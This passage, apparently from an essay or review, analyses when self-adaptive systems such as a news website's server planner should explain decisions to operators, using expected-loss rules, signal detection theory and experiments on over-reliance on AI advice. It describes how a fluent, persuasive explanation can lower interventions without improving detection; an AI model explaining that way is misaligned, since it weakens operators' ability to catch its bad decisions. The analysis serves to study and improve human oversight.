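| New | 30 minutes | 15.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| New | 10 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Experienced | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Experienced | 10 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

In the top row, for example, acting at once gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 minutes, and reading first gives 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 30 = 9.3 minutes.

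In a stochastic game, the attackers choose how long to continue. The worst case for a new operator is a 30-minute attack, so the system explains, which limits the expected disruption to 9.3 minutes instead of 15. In an MDP, the designers would have to assign a probability to the longer attack. Explaining would be better for the new operator if that probability were above 5%, so the game and the MDP would usually agree. The experienced operator should act at once in every case, because the explanation takes more time than it saves.

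Li and colleagues present their website as a representative scenario. Such a scenario can show how the planner weighs an explanation, but not whether real operators respond to the explanation as assumed in the model.

### An industrial control system

Adepu and colleagues evaluated the framework for operators on the loop using a realistic, adaptive industrial control system. A hypothetical water-treatment plant illustrates the problem such an operator faces. A sensor reports that a tank is almost full, so the software closes the inlet valve. If the reading is right, the operator should leave the valve closed. But if an attacker has falsified the reading, the tank may run dry and damage the pumps.

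An operator who sees only a closed valve has little information for judging the decision. If the screen shows which sensor caused the decision and its reading, the operator can compare it with another sensor or send somebody to look at the tank. But the tank keeps draining while the operator reads. The explanation could also mislead the operator, because a precise but falsified reading is a convincing reason to leave the valve closed. The explanation would then accurately report what produced the decision and still cause the bad judgement that the framework counts as a cost.

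### A simplified rule

The following rule is a simplified illustration of the same idea, not a formula from these papers. It applies to one decision and an operator on the loop, and uses these quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the decision is bad.
- *L* is the loss if the operator misses a bad decision, and *V* is the loss if the operator vetoes a good one.
- *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the catch rates without and with the explanation.
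- *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the false-veto rates without and with it.
- *D* is the cost of the delay.

Without an explanation, the expected loss is *pL*(1 − *h*₀) + (1 − *p*)*Vf*₀. With one, it is *pL*(1 − *h*₁) + (1 − *p*)*Vf*₁ + *D*. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the rule. The system should explain if

*pL*(*h*₁ − *h*₀) + (1 − *p*)*V*(*f*₀ − *f*₁) > *D*

The left side is the benefit of catching more bad decisions plus the benefit of vetoing fewer good ones. Suppose *L* is 100, *V* is 10 and *D* is 3, and the explanation raises the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and lowers the false-veto rate from 0.2 to 0.1.

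If one decision in five is bad, *p* is 0.2 and the benefit is 0.2 × 100 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 × 0.1 = 4.8. That is more than 3, so the system should explain. If one in twenty is bad, the benefit is 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, so the system should not explain. Explaining and not explaining are equally good when *p* is about 0.105.

The rule also helps to choose the content. Suppose the figures above describe a table with both options' scores, and the alternative is a single sentence that costs only 1 in delay. The sentence raises the catch rate to 0.7 and lowers the false-veto rate to 0.15. After subtracting the cost of delay, the net benefits are:

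| Probability that the decision is bad | One sentence | Table of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.03 | −1.05 |
| 0.10 | +0.45 | −0.10 |
| 0.20 | +1.40 | +1.80 |

The best choice is no explanation at 0.05, the sentence at 0.10 and the table at 0.20. The website could also show the sentence first and the table only if the operator selects it. Blumreiter and colleagues recommend this kind of interactive exploration because an explanation often raises further questions.

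A misleading explanation can fail the rule even when the delay does no harm. If the sentence about slow pages lowered the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.5, losses from missed bad decisions would rise by 2 when *p* is 0.2. Even if it also halved the false-veto rate, that would reduce losses by only 0.8, so the site would do better without the explanation.

How much a delay matters depends on the operator's role. An operator in the loop holds up the action while reading the explanation. With an operator on the loop, a delay matters mainly if the decision was bad and needs reversing. In both cases, reading also takes time from the operator's other work.

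Evaluating a simple rule takes almost no time, but a detailed model may take too long to solve during a traffic spike. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing a system's possible situations into states and calculating in advance how much explanation each one requires. At runtime, a component only has to recognise the current state and look up how much to explain.

### Giving notice in advance

Some of the delay from involving an operator can come before the decision. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) treats a preparatory notification as another tactic available to the system. The notice interrupts the operator before a task begins, giving them time to turn to the task and understand its context. Its model, which draws on cognitive science research on attention, helps the system decide when to send a notice and in what form. The model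 allows for differences in training and for operators who ignore the notice. The paper's example is people and robots delivering goods together.

At 19:50, the news website's forecast might show that traffic could double by 20:00. The site could notify the operator that someone may soon have to install a server by hand, giving the operator time to find the instructions and finish other work before the request arrives.

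Suppose the operator reads such a notice 70% of the time. Reading it loses 1 unit by interrupting other work, but saves 4 units if the task arrives. If the probability of the task is *q*, the expected benefit is 0.7 × (4*q* − 1), which is positive when *q* is above one quarter. A well-trained operator who needs less preparation might save only 1.5 units, and *q* would then have to be above two thirds.

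In this example, the 70% affects the size of the benefit but not whether to send the notice, since an unread notice does neither good nor harm. The 70% could matter more over many evenings. A site that sends a notice whenever *q* is just above one quarter will be wrong almost three times out of four, and the operator may stop reading the notices. The planner should therefore account for how a false alarm affects the way operators treat later notices.

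### Adjusting to the person

In the attack example, experienced and new operators needed different treatment. *A Probabilistic Model for Personality Trait Focused Explainability* distinguishes people by personality traits instead of experience, adding the traits to a probabilistic model that determines how much explanation to give. The paper demonstrates the approach with Grid, a virtual game in which a person and a system interact.

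Personality could affect how long operators read or how readily they accept a system's reasons, but *h*₀ depends on what they know about the website, which can differ greatly between two equally cautious operators. Personality traits are also relatively stable, whereas Camara and colleagues point out that attention and ability change within the same person. A personality questionnaire won't show that an operator has been awake for 16 hours. A small expected saving in reading time would also hardly justify an employer collecting personality data about its staff.

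*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* proposes tailoring explanations to people's preferences, attention and prior knowledge of the system. As people gain experience, they may want to hide some types of explanation. According to the paper, the explanation model also has to change when the system does, for example after a software update. The website should therefore show a hidden explanation again if it gains a new tactic or somebody changes the weights, because the operator's experience no longer fully applies.

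### Surprise, rarity and cost as triggers

A system can also use simpler signs that someone needs an explanation. Leue and colleagues trace this need to a lack of understanding. Bencomo and colleagues expected explanations to resolve the surprise that hard-to-predict adaptive behaviour causes. Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021) likewise hold in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* that people need explanations when a system doesn't behave as they expect.

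In one typical smart-home mismatch they describe, Bob turns on the dishwasher at seven in the evening, but it doesn't start because the system gives priority to a rule he set earlier to save electricity at peak times. The news website has the same kind of conflict when it drops images that the operator has just restored. A notice explaining the conflict would be more useful than another account of the traffic.

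Sadeghi and colleagues also say that an explanation is more necessary when the behaviour is complex, costly or rare. They want systems to use these three factors to avoid giving people too many explanations. Their example of cost is a greenhouse with hundreds of seeds. Its owners will want reasons before they follow advice to lower the temperature, but they would care less about the reasons for a film recommendation.

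The simplified rule helps show why these factors matter. A decision with serious consequences has a high *L*. A complex or unfamiliar decision is harder to judge without help, so *h*₀ is lower and an explanation can improve it more. *p* may also be higher in rare situations, because developers have had fewer chances to find out whether the system handles them well.

The definition of rarity should cover circumstances as well as actions, though. If the trigger counts only actions, dropping images is routine even during the flood. A trigger that also took circumstances into account could detect that most of the traffic was going to a page of evacuation maps that hardly anybody had read before, and would be much more likely to alert the operator to the bad decision.

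### Comparing expected and actual behaviour

Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, turn surprise into a test that software can run. Their main example is a wind turbine that receives commands from the control system of a wind park. The turbine's software produces an explanation only when the turbine can't behave as the park expects:

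1. The software combines two models of the turbine. The park's model has three states: shutdown, reduced speed and normal operation. The turbine's own model adds internal states such as blade adjustment.
2. A solver checks whether both models can reach the same final state, given the park's command and the turbine's conditions. If they can, the turbine doesn't need to explain anything.
3. If they can't, the solver returns a set of statements that cannot all be true together.
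4. The software removes the turbine's conditions from this set one at a time, starting with the one that has the highest weight, until the models can agree. The removed conditions are the explanation.

In the test, the park commands normal operation, but the turbine adjusts its blades because the wind is above a limit. The explanation produced is the wind speed. Dropping the rule that requires this adjustment would also make the models agree, so the weights determine whether the explanation is the wind speed or the rule. This matters to human operators because they can't change the wind but may want to dispute the rule.

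The method also worked on a traffic controller that orders cars to proceed when one of them has detected a pedestrian. Finding the explanation took 0.07 seconds with one car and 0.60 seconds with ten. For the turbine, the time rose with the detail of the model, from 0.22 seconds for 10 states to 71.52 seconds for 31. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to solve these problems in real time. They plan to store explanations in advance for the problematic situations they expect, which would not cover unexpected ones.

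In both examples, the explanation goes to another system, whose expectations engineers can write down. To use the test for operators, developers would need a model of what operators expect, and it would have to change as operators learned. They could start by asking operators, after a sample of decisions, whether they had expected the action.

A more basic weakness of surprise as a trigger for oversight is that the most dangerous bad decisions look normal, so they surprise nobody. Explaining a good decision to a surprised operator can still keep them from wrongly vetoing it, since they already suspect that something is wrong.

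A trigger that responds only to surprise may therefore improve the false-veto rate more than the catch rate. In the earlier example, where *p* was 0.2, reducing false vetoes contributed only 0.8 of the total benefit of 4.8, which is less than the 3 needed to justify an explanation. A surprise trigger is best combined with one that responds to unusual circumstances, even when the action is ordinary.

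### Numbers that nobody has measured

The more serious objection to this approach is that most of its numbers are guesses. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model for the news website assumes that explanations improve the operator's chance of success. The simplified rule needs four rates for each kind of decision and explanation, and perhaps for each operator. Beyer and colleagues found no standard method for evaluating self-explaining systems, so developers can't look these rates up.

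A small error in an estimate can reverse the choice. With *p* at 0.2, the table of scores was worth showing because it raised the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.8. If it raises the rate only to 0.7, the benefit falls from 4.8 to 2.8 and the site should show no explanation. When a planner calculates expected utility to several decimal places, it can be easy to overlook that someone guessed the most important input.

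Defenders of the approach can reply that every alternative also relies on guesses. Developers who explain every decision are assuming that explanations take little time to read, while those who explain none are assuming that explanations don't help. Writing the assumptions down at least lets people dispute them. Developers can also try a range of values. If explaining is better for every plausible catch rate, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the answer changes within that range, they know which rate to measure, and can do so by staging incidents with and without the explanation.

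This reply is convincing when the difference is large, such as when an explanation takes a few seconds to read and concerns an action that could flood a building. It is much less convincing for close calls, where a simple fixed rule would probably work as well as a detailed model and be easier for operators to learn.

### A system that can't tell when it is wrong

The system also has to estimate *p*, the probability that its own decision is bad. During the flood, nothing in the website's score indicates that the decision is bad. If the system estimates *p* at 0.02, the expected benefit of explaining is 0.4 + 0.98 = 1.38, and it gives no explanation. But the decision is bad, so the true value of *p* is 1 and the true benefit is 20. The system is most likely to omit an explanation when its decision is wrong for a reason outside its model.

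The site's owners also have to set the losses *L* and *V* by their own standards. If the planner calculated them from its own score, it would count rescuing the evacuation maps as a loss and would rate whatever explanation discourages intervention as the best.

It is better to take *p* from outside the planner too. A company could review past decisions and calculate how often they were bad. In the invented month described earlier, 10 of 100 decisions were bad, so *p* = 0.1. At that value, a one-sentence explanation is worth showing, but the full table isn't.

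An average from past months still obscures cases like the flood, because most busy evenings involve football results, not emergencies. Separate figures for different circumstances would help, as would outside signals such as an official weather warning or a disagreement between two sensors. A narrow margin between the options can also be a useful signal, because a small error in one weight could then reverse the choice. But a wide margin is little evidence that the choice is right, since dropping images would score much higher even during the flood if the site's score gave them no weight.

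The system could also explain some decisions at random, much as a learner tries other actions to check its estimates. Explaining one in twenty of the website's decisions would mean about seven explanations a day. At a *p* of 0.05, each table of scores has a net cost of 1.05, for a total of about 7.6 a day. The benefit would cover this cost if the sample led the company to prevent one additional missed bad decision every 13 days. The company could also use the sample to find errors in the assumed rates by comparing what operators did with and without an explanation.

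### What silence does to later decisions

The simplified rule accounts for only one decision, but operators remember what they read. An operator who has read many explanations learns how the website trades off images against money, and may then recognise a bad decision without help. If the site seldom explains its decisions, the operator will have less of this knowledge in an emergency.

Suppose one explanation raises the unaided catch rate from 0.60 to 0.62 for the next 15 decisions. At a *p* of 0.05, each decision gains 0.05 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.1, for a total of 1.5. Adding the immediate benefit of 1.95 gives 3.45. If an explanation needs a benefit of more than 3 to justify the operator's time, it is therefore worth giving, even though the immediate benefit alone is too small.

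The obvious remedy is to include the operator's knowledge in the planner's state, and to let it grow with each explanation and fade over time. The planner can then use some of the operator's attention now to get better oversight later. But this adds two parameters, the rates at which operators learn and forget, and people probably differ widely in both.

It may be simpler to move the teaching to a quiet period. If the burden of reading is 1 instead of 3 on a slow morning, the immediate benefit of 1.95 would already justify it, provided that the operator could still reverse the decision. Reviewing decisions that can no longer be reversed can't provide that immediate benefit, but it can still prepare the operator for the next busy evening. The site could choose instructive examples for this review, including correct decisions it made for reasons most operators wouldn't guess.

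Silence can also mislead operators. If the website explains only the decisions it rates as doubtful, operators may come to assume that unexplained decisions are sound. Suppose this lowers their catch rate for unexplained decisions from 0.6 to 0.4. At a *p* of 0.05, the extra missed decisions add a loss of 1.0, almost as much as the 1.05 that silence saves. Operators might also veto fewer good decisions, which would offset some of the loss on ordinary evenings. That wouldn't help in the flood, when the site is silent because it doesn't detect the problem.

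Operators therefore need to know that silence means the site found no reason to interrupt them. They should also be able to request an explanation of any decision. Greenyer and colleagues describe a project that keeps all possibly relevant information in an explanation base, with plans to filter it according to the question. With such a record, the website could stay silent by default and still explain immediately why the maps had gone if an operator asked.

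## How to tell better oversight from greater trust

The value of an explanation depends on how it changes the catch rate and the false-veto rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports that research on people who make decisions with AI has mostly measured trust instead. Trust is easier to measure, because a questionnaire takes a few minutes and nobody has to establish which decisions were bad. But an explanation can increase an operator's trust in the news website while making their supervision of it worse.

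### Five outcomes

An explanation can affect at least five things, and each needs its own measure:

| Outcome | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowing why the system acts as it does, and what it would do in other conditions | A quiz, or a task of predicting the system's decisions |
| Confidence | How sure operators are of their own judgement | A rating after each judgement |
| Trust | The attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation | A questionnaire |
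| Reliance | Letting the system's decisions stand | A count of what operators do |
| Oversight | Telling good decisions from bad ones in time, and acting on the difference | Catch rate and false-veto rate, on decisions whose quality the researchers know |

One of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. An operator who distrusts the website may still let every decision stand because they are busy answering the phone, which is high reliance with low trust. Another may feel certain that the site dropped its images for speed, and be wrong. Asking people whether they understood an explanation measures their confidence more than their understanding. Mueller and colleagues see more promise in having people predict a system's decisions and interviewing them afterwards.

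Raees and Papangelis distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Similarly, *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) counts trust as warranted if people can judge when to rely on a system's output and when to reject it. Both ideas are close to oversight, but oversight also requires the operator to act before the damage is done.

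*Towards Understanding Trust in Self-adaptive Systems* (Van Landuyt, Halász et al., 2024) reviews 16 articles from SEAMS, the main conference on self-adaptive systems. It catalogues the quality attributes that trust influences, the roles participants play in establishing it, and the ways researchers describe or quantify it. The paper describes trust as a broad concept covering diverse notions, so two studies that report higher trust may not have measured the same thing.

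### The argument from trust

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, write that the information a system gives people should build trust, so that they accept its decisions. People often extend this reasoning to supervision:

1. Explanations help operators understand the system.
2. Operators who understand the system trust it more.
3. Operators who trust the system supervise it better.

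The first premise holds for only some explanations. The sentence about protecting users from slow pages misled operators about why the site dropped its images. Even with an accurate explanation, operators may learn to predict the site's decisions without learning that the score doesn't account for what the images show.

The second premise is that the system deserves more trust than it has. An operator who learns about that gap in the score ought to trust the site less during a flood. A questionnaire would record this drop as a failure of the explanation, even though the site's owners should want it. Trust can also rise without understanding. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe justifications, which argue that a decision is correct without showing how the system made it.

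The third premise is the weakest. Operators who trust a system more will probably intervene less, and this improves supervision only if they were intervening too often. That can be true of a new operator who restores the images every evening, and it may be true of a company whose staff distrust the system so much that they switch it off. But an operator who already misses bad decisions needs to be more suspicious of those particular decisions, and a general rise in trust makes that less likely.

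### One hundred adaptations

Signal detection theory can show whether an operator has become better at telling good decisions from bad ones or has only become more lenient. Psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, and *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that researchers have since applied it to radar, medical diagnosis and policing. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect a system's errors.

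In the theory, every decision gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad decisions give more evidence on average than good ones, but the amounts vary, so they overlap. In the basic version, the amounts for good and bad decisions each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread. The operator stops a decision when the evidence passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for good and bad decisions, measured in standard deviations. At zero, good and bad decisions look the same to the operator. The threshold is separate from sensitivity, since an operator can become stricter or more lenient without getting better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

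In this invented case, the news website makes 100 adaptation decisions, of which 20 are bad. Three equally skilled operators supervise these decisions. The first gets no explanation. The second gets a persuasive explanation, a fluent assurance that the site weighed its options carefully. The third gets an informative explanation, which includes the rejected option, the prices and forecast behind the choice, and the pages affected.

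| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions stopped, out of 20 | 12 | 6 | 16 |
| Good decisions stopped, out of 80 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| False-veto rate | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 76 | 82 | 88 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

To calculate d′, software converts both rates into positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

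d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-veto rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Without an explanation, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09. With the persuasive explanation, it is almost the same, at −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12. The second operator is no better at telling good decisions from bad ones, and only the threshold has moved, from 0.84 to 1.64 standard deviations above the average good decision.

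Accuracy still rises from 76 to 82. Good decisions are four times as common as bad ones, so the 12 false vetoes that the persuasive text prevents outweigh the 6 extra misses. A study that reported only accuracy and trust would probably show the persuasive explanation improving both. However, an operator who left all 100 decisions alone would make 80 correct judgements, 4 more than the first operator.

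Suppose each missed bad decision costs 10 and each false veto costs 1. The losses are then:

| | Missed bad decisions | False vetoes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 × 10 | 16 × 1 | 96 |
| Persuasive | 14 × 10 | 4 × 1 | 144 |
| Informative | 4 × 10 | 8 × 1 | 48 |

Compared with no explanation, the persuasive explanation raises the loss by half and the informative one cuts it by half. Persuasion adds 6 misses and removes 12 false vetoes, so it would reduce the loss if a miss counted less than twice as much as a false veto. The informative explanation reduces both kinds of error, so it lowers the loss however they are weighted.

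The best threshold depends on these costs and on how common bad decisions are, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false veto, the operator should stop any decision that has more than a one-in-eleven chance of being bad. All three operators are more lenient than this. An operator with a d′ of 1.1 who used the best threshold would on average stop 18.3 bad decisions and 48.9 good ones, for a loss of about 66.

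The company could therefore cut the first operator's loss from 96 to about 66 without any explanation, by telling operators to intervene more readily. Reversing about 60% of the site's good decisions might cause other problems, though, such as pictures that appear and disappear for readers. With the informative explanation and the best threshold, the loss would be about 35. Instructions alone can move a threshold, so an explanation is worth adding only if it raises d′.

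A single d′ can still hide a dangerous weakness. *Fairness On The Ground* points out that the two-curve model can't represent every plausible pattern of evidence. Suppose 10 of the 20 bad decisions are obvious and the other 10, like dropping the evacuation maps, look exactly like good ones. An operator who stops all the obvious ones and 20% of everything else stops 12 bad decisions and 16 good ones. The first operator had the same figures, so a d′ of 1.1 could describe someone who can't detect the hidden failures. Researchers should therefore also report the catch rate for each kind of bad decision.

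### Experiments on over-reliance

The persuasive explanation is a hypothetical example, but experiments on AI-assisted decisions, in which a person receives advice and makes the final decision, have found much the same pattern. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and it corresponds to an operator's misses.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with the help of an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Some participants in each group also received written explanations. The advice was correct 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right.

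People followed 67.8% of the correct advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the fullest, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If each override is treated as a veto, these averages give a d′ of about 0.3 for the plain display and 0.4 for the full one. Participants followed more advice but became hardly any better at telling correct advice from wrong. Following more advice still improved their judgements overall because most of it was correct. In 100 cases, those rates would give about 62 correct judgements with the plain display and 67 with the full one.

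Showing participants the separate assessments changed their behaviour only when the two agreed, and they took that agreement as proof. An operator of the news website could make the same mistake, because a traffic forecast and a score calculated from that forecast will always appear to support each other.

Broader reviews also give little reason to assume that explanations help. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, although such a combination can still outperform the person alone. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations brought no further improvement over the AI's predictions alone.

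Raees and Papangelis searched for studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and found 22 among 729 search results. The interventions that researchers tried, including explanations, improved appropriate reliance in 7 studies, harmed it in 5, and had no explicit effect in 6. These results show that such interventions do not reliably work, although the count ignores how large and how careful each study was.

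An average effect can also hide opposite effects on different people. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI's suggestion differed from a participant's first choice. With text explanations, people without AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Experienced participants switched to a wrong suggestion most often when the explanation was a bar chart (59.0%). A company that tested only its senior staff might choose a format that works badly for newcomers.

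Some explanations and procedures did reduce over-reliance, or increased the use of correct advice without adding to it:

- **Importance rankings.** In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite, explanations showing which features mattered led people to adopt more correct advice without overriding less of the wrong advice. That is a real gain in sensitivity, from a format that earlier looked unpromising for operators.
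- **Visible contradictions.** When an explanation contained inconsistencies, people relied less on incorrect answers specifically.
- **Cognitive forcing.** This makes people think before they can accept the advice. It reduced over-reliance but took more effort.
- **Discussing the parts.** People relied on advice more appropriately when they gave an opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed the conflicts with the system.
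- **Selective highlighting.** *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites a study in which highlighting the parts of an explanation that matched a person's own reasoning reduced over-reliance.

Most of these give people something to check or a reason to check it. Mishra and colleagues also cite work in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they received an explanation. This is another reason to give operators figures they can compare with the bill, not just a verdict.

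### From advice to supervision

Most participants in these experiments were not operators. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance, but not enough. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online handled questions that the AI got wrong. When participants saw only the AI's answer, the over-reliance rate was 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for the online recruits. When they saw written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the tutors' advantage may depend on the format of the explanation.

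Participants also had to give an answer in every case, often once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. An operator on the loop gets involved only after the system has acted, and the decision stands if the operator does nothing. This probably makes misses more common among operators than among people who have to answer. It also makes reliance harder to measure, because the log looks the same whether an operator approved of a decision or never looked at it.

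Long shifts add to the problem. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, whereas an experiment lasts about an hour and presents one case after another. According to *From Text to Trust*, people under time pressure may follow AI suggestions blindly and decide faster but less accurately. A traffic spike after hours of quiet puts operators under that kind of pressure.

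Website operators also get less feedback than participants did in the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), because operators never see how the rejected option would have turned out. The participants learned after each answer whether the advice had been right, and within a few rounds they adjusted how much they relied on it. According to the paper, such prompt feedback may be rare outside the laboratory.

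Operators may have an advantage over used-car buyers, because a planner can show its rejected option, prices and weights, while a buyer who doubts the AI's valuation has no calculation to inspect. Operators may also know facts that the planner lacks, such as that a river has burst its banks. Experiments on explanations of plans and adaptations are closer to the operators' situation. The used-car percentages can't be used as estimates for operators, but they are reason enough not to accept higher trust or compliance as evidence of better oversight.

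### What oversight needs besides information

A good explanation may still leave the catch rate low, for reasons unrelated to its content. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** They can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A button that restores the images fails this test if the site drops them again at the next cycle.
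- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. During the flood, the operator has to know that the maps are missing and that extra servers would bring them back.
- **Self-control.** They can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk. An operator whose bonus depends on low server costs has a reason to leave the maps off.

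According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. An operator who had no working button, or no way of knowing about the maps, wasn't responsible, even if the company blames them.

Explanations mainly improve operators' epistemic access. They can't fix a broken override button or make a tired operator alert. Time pressure can limit both what operators know and what they can do, for example when they have only a moment to overrule a decision. Accountability may make operators more attentive because they have to justify their actions, but if they must file a report after every override, they may let a doubtful decision stand to avoid the paperwork.

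Sterz and colleagues also describe protecting independent judgement by having people form their own view before they see the system's output. On the website, an operator could choose between dropping images and adding servers before learning what the site had done. This would be impractical for all 144 daily decisions but feasible for a sample, and disagreements would show which decisions to examine.

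Gaube and colleagues break the task down further, which helps locate a failure. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires that the overseer is able to act and that the action is feasible at that moment. If the screen never showed which pages had lost their images, the flood is a failure of availability. If it showed them in small print below five charts, the operator may not have noticed them, and rewording the explanation would not help much.

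Sterz and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by the overseer's situation, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise requires a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Outcomes ultimately matter most, but they are a poor guide when bad decisions are rare. After a month without a flood, an attentive operator and an inattentive one may have identical records, so someone has to create bad decisions on purpose to tell them apart.

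### A study that could tell the difference

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking oversight. An auditor can go through a checklist, confirming for example that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. This takes little effort, but the auditor has to assume that oversight works. The auditor can instead watch overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and overrule the decisions they should. A sound test of the second kind for explanations of adaptation decisions could look like this.

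The participants are professional operators of services like the news website, but they did not build the website itself. They all receive the same training, including practice with the controls.

**Seeded decisions.** A simulated copy of the site makes 100 adaptation decisions, 20 of them bad. Five rest on an outdated server price, five on a wrong forecast and five on a badly chosen weight. In the last five, the score omits something that matters, as with the evacuation maps. The site's owners, who haven't seen the explanations, agree beforehand on which decisions are bad. Some good decisions should look odd, such as starting a server early because of a correct forecast. Otherwise, the study will underestimate how often operators veto good decisions.

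**Time pressure.** Each decision takes effect at once, and operators have one minute to reverse it while they also answer messages from colleagues. A late reversal counts as a miss. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with a similar time limit, after which the evidence and explanations disappeared and participants had to decide. The experiment also let participants choose to do more research and asked them why. Operators should have that option too, since sending someone to check is often the right response.

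One group of operators gets no explanation, one gets a placebo and one gets the real explanation. The placebo matches the real explanation in length, layout and polish, but nothing in it could help distinguish a good decision from a bad one. It could read, "The site compared the available options using current traffic data and chose the one that best serves its goals." Any effect the placebo has must come from the presence of an explanation, not its content. All three groups need access to the same underlying data, because otherwise the real explanation might help only by supplying facts that a plain table could have supplied. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, held the evidence fixed in this way with language models as the overseers, and found that longer accounts of supposed checking made some models reject more correct work.

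Researchers record all five outcomes. Before they see any results, they decide how heavily to weigh misses and false vetoes. They wait until the end to tell operators which decisions were bad, because earlier feedback would give them information that operators of a live site seldom get.

Operators should do better than simple rules that need no judgement. In the invented case, never intervening would lead to a loss of 200, and reversing every decision would lead to a loss of 80. The first operator's loss of 96 is better than never intervening but worse than reversing every decision.

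A study like this needs more operators than most companies employ. With 100 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for one operator whose measured d′ is 1.1 runs from about 0.5 to 1.7. If d′ typically varied by 0.5 from one operator to another (a guess), a study with three groups of 20 operators could estimate the difference between any two groups to within about 0.4. It could detect the improvement from 1.1 to 2.1 in the invented case, but not a gain of 0.2.

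The pattern of results matters more than any single measure:

| Result, compared with the placebo | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Higher d′ | The content of the explanation improved oversight |
| Same d′, fewer interventions of both kinds | The explanation was more persuasive |
| Better predictions, same d′ | Operators learned how the system works but not when it goes wrong |
| Higher d′ only for wrong prices and forecasts | The explanation exposed errors in the score's inputs but not in the score itself |
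| Higher trust, nothing else | Operators liked the explanation |

The fourth result is quite likely for any explanation built only from the planner's record, which contains server prices but not the importance of an evacuation map.

Seeding one bad decision in five also makes the test unlike ordinary work. Operators who expect many errors will probably intervene more readily than they would on a live site. If only 2% of decisions were bad, the study would need 1,000 decisions, about a week of the website's output, to include 20 bad ones. A practical compromise is to run the main study at the one-in-five rate, then watch a few operators for several ordinary shifts with one or two staged failures.

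Langer and colleagues also note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for instance after an update or a change of staff, and that results from one setting may not transfer to another. They suggest combining the two approaches, with an empirical test where a checklist leaves the answer unclear. The website's owners could use a checklist to confirm that the restore button works and that the screen shows the affected pages. The owners would run the full study only for a new kind of explanation, and stage a few failures whenever somebody added a tactic to the site or changed its weights.

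## What studies with people have found

An experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues has some features of such a study. Participants judged whether each of a robot's routes through a building was the best one available for a person with certain priorities. The routes were a mixture of good and bad decisions, and the researchers knew which were which.

### Judging a robot's routes

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. All had completed more than 50,000 tasks there with an approval rate above 97%, and had passed a test of the arithmetic the experiment required. The researchers excluded seven people who gave invalid answers to the check questions, leaving 49 who received no explanations and 50 who did.

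Each participant got a cost profile that put a price on travel time, collisions and intrusiveness, such as $1 per second of travel. They applied these prices to three routes. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with the participant's priorities, so its route was the best available. In the other half, it had planned with different, randomly chosen priorities.

Everyone saw the robot's route on a map, along with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The explanation group also got contrastive explanations covering one to three alternative routes.

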